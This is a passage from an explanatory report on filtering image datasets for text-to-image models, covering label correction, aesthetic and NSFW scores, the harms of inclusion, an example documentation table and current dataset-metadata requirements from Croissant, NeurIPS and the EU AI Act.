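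Pham and colleagues proved that this loss is correct on average, no matter how poor the automatic labels are. In their experiments, using it with human labels for only a quarter of the pairs gave results close to those of training with human labels for every pair. They trained image generators directly, so nobody has shown that the same correction would make a filter fairer.

The automatic labeller must not have been trained on the same human labels, or the correction shrinks towards zero. The method also treats human choices as the truth. It can stop a score from drifting away from what people prefer, but if people prefer attractive faces or ignore part of the prompt, the corrected score will reflect that.

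Collecting several ratings for each picture would help with unusual styles. According to Taylor and colleagues, the AI-generated pictures behind the LAION aesthetic score averaged only 1.2 ratings each. The photographs averaged about 210, and those that divided opinion tended to be unconventional, but averaging the ratings hid this disagreement. A team could keep the spread of ratings and treat a divisive picture differently from one that everybody finds mediocre.

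Taylor and colleagues argue for scores that describe a property, such as photorealism, and against building a better universal aesthetic score. They suggest that LAION's score already mostly measures photorealism. A team that knew it was filtering for photorealism would not apply the score to Cubist paintings.

### Letting users filter for themselves

A team can also release all its images with their scores, as *DiffusionDB* did, and let users choose their own thresholds. This does little harm when the scores measure alignment or aesthetics, because the worst images are only ugly or don't match their prompts.

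NSFW scores are riskier to release together with the images, because someone can sort by score and extract the most explicit ones. Restricting access reduces this risk. A team can also publish only the scores, categories and decisions for the rejected images, so that outsiders can calculate retention rates but can't restore the images. Many users will probably keep the default threshold, so the team still has to choose it carefully.

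### When including more people does harm

All these corrections assume that a group benefits from having more images in the dataset, which Taylor and colleagues warn isn't always true. People use image generators to make nude pictures of women without their consent, and a dataset with more pictures of women may make a model better at this. Being included can also harm artists. The LAION aesthetic score favours images from sites where they sell their work, and generators trained on such work now compete with them.

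The objection is strongest for photographs and artworks that people never agreed to share for training. Generated images usually don't depict a particular person, but they can still teach a model to draw a group more convincingly. Leaving women out is a poor protection because it also makes the model worse at drawing female doctors and swimmers. It makes more sense for a team to restore ordinary pictures of women that the NSFW detector wrongly removed, without adding sexualised ones.

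The check also creates sensitive information. A file that lists the guessed race of the person in every picture could help someone search for members of one group. Publishing only each group's retention rate avoids this.

### What the documentation should state

For the invented dataset of 10,000 images, the filtering part of the documentation could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
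| Definition | Explicit sex and full nudity are unsuitable; swimwear and statues are suitable |
| Filters | Name, version and CLIP model of each filter, in the order of use |
| Thresholds | The value for each filter, its scale, and how the team chose it |
| Removal counts | NSFW detector 137, alignment score 245, both 8; in total 374 of 10,000 |
| Measured errors | 10 of 137 flagged images unsuitable (precision 7%); none of 1,000 unflagged images unsuitable, so recall is between about 25% and 100% |
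| Retention by group | Swimming 80%, women swimming 68%, men swimming 92%, other subjects 97% to 98% |
| Group labels | Subjects from the prompts; perceived gender from software, with its measured error rate |
| Corrections | Any quotas, weights or human review, and the retention rates afterwards |
| Rejected images | Whether others can get the images, or only their scores |

The wide range for recall is a limitation that readers should be able to see. The alignment score also needs an error measurement, such as the share of images it rejects that people consider a good match.

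### What current standards require

Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main standard for machine-readable dataset descriptions. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines an extension for responsible AI, with fields for preprocessing, missing data, known biases and annotation software. Most of these fields accept free text, and none is specifically for thresholds, removal counts or retention rates. Version 1.1 of the main format, from January 2026, can also record which processing steps and software produced a dataset, a file or a single record.

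NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required the responsible-AI information for new datasets in 2026. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without it. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, authors should report the filtering steps, known biases and whether the data is synthetic, and leaving out required fields may lead to rejection. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* tells authors to describe the actual distribution instead of writing that a dataset "may contain demographic bias", and a retention table would do this well.

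The requirement fills a large gap in dataset documentation. *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that authors completed the responsible-AI sections of dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a major hosting site, less than 2% of the time.

European law requires less detail about filters. Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires information about the removal of illegal content, but lets companies keep their precise curation methods and the exact mix of sources confidential. One stated aim is to help other companies assess how diverse the training data is, which is hard without retention rates or a breakdown of the content.

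A dataset team can already record its thresholds and removal counts in Croissant's preprocessing field and its retention rates in the field for biases. It can publish the log of removals as a separate file.
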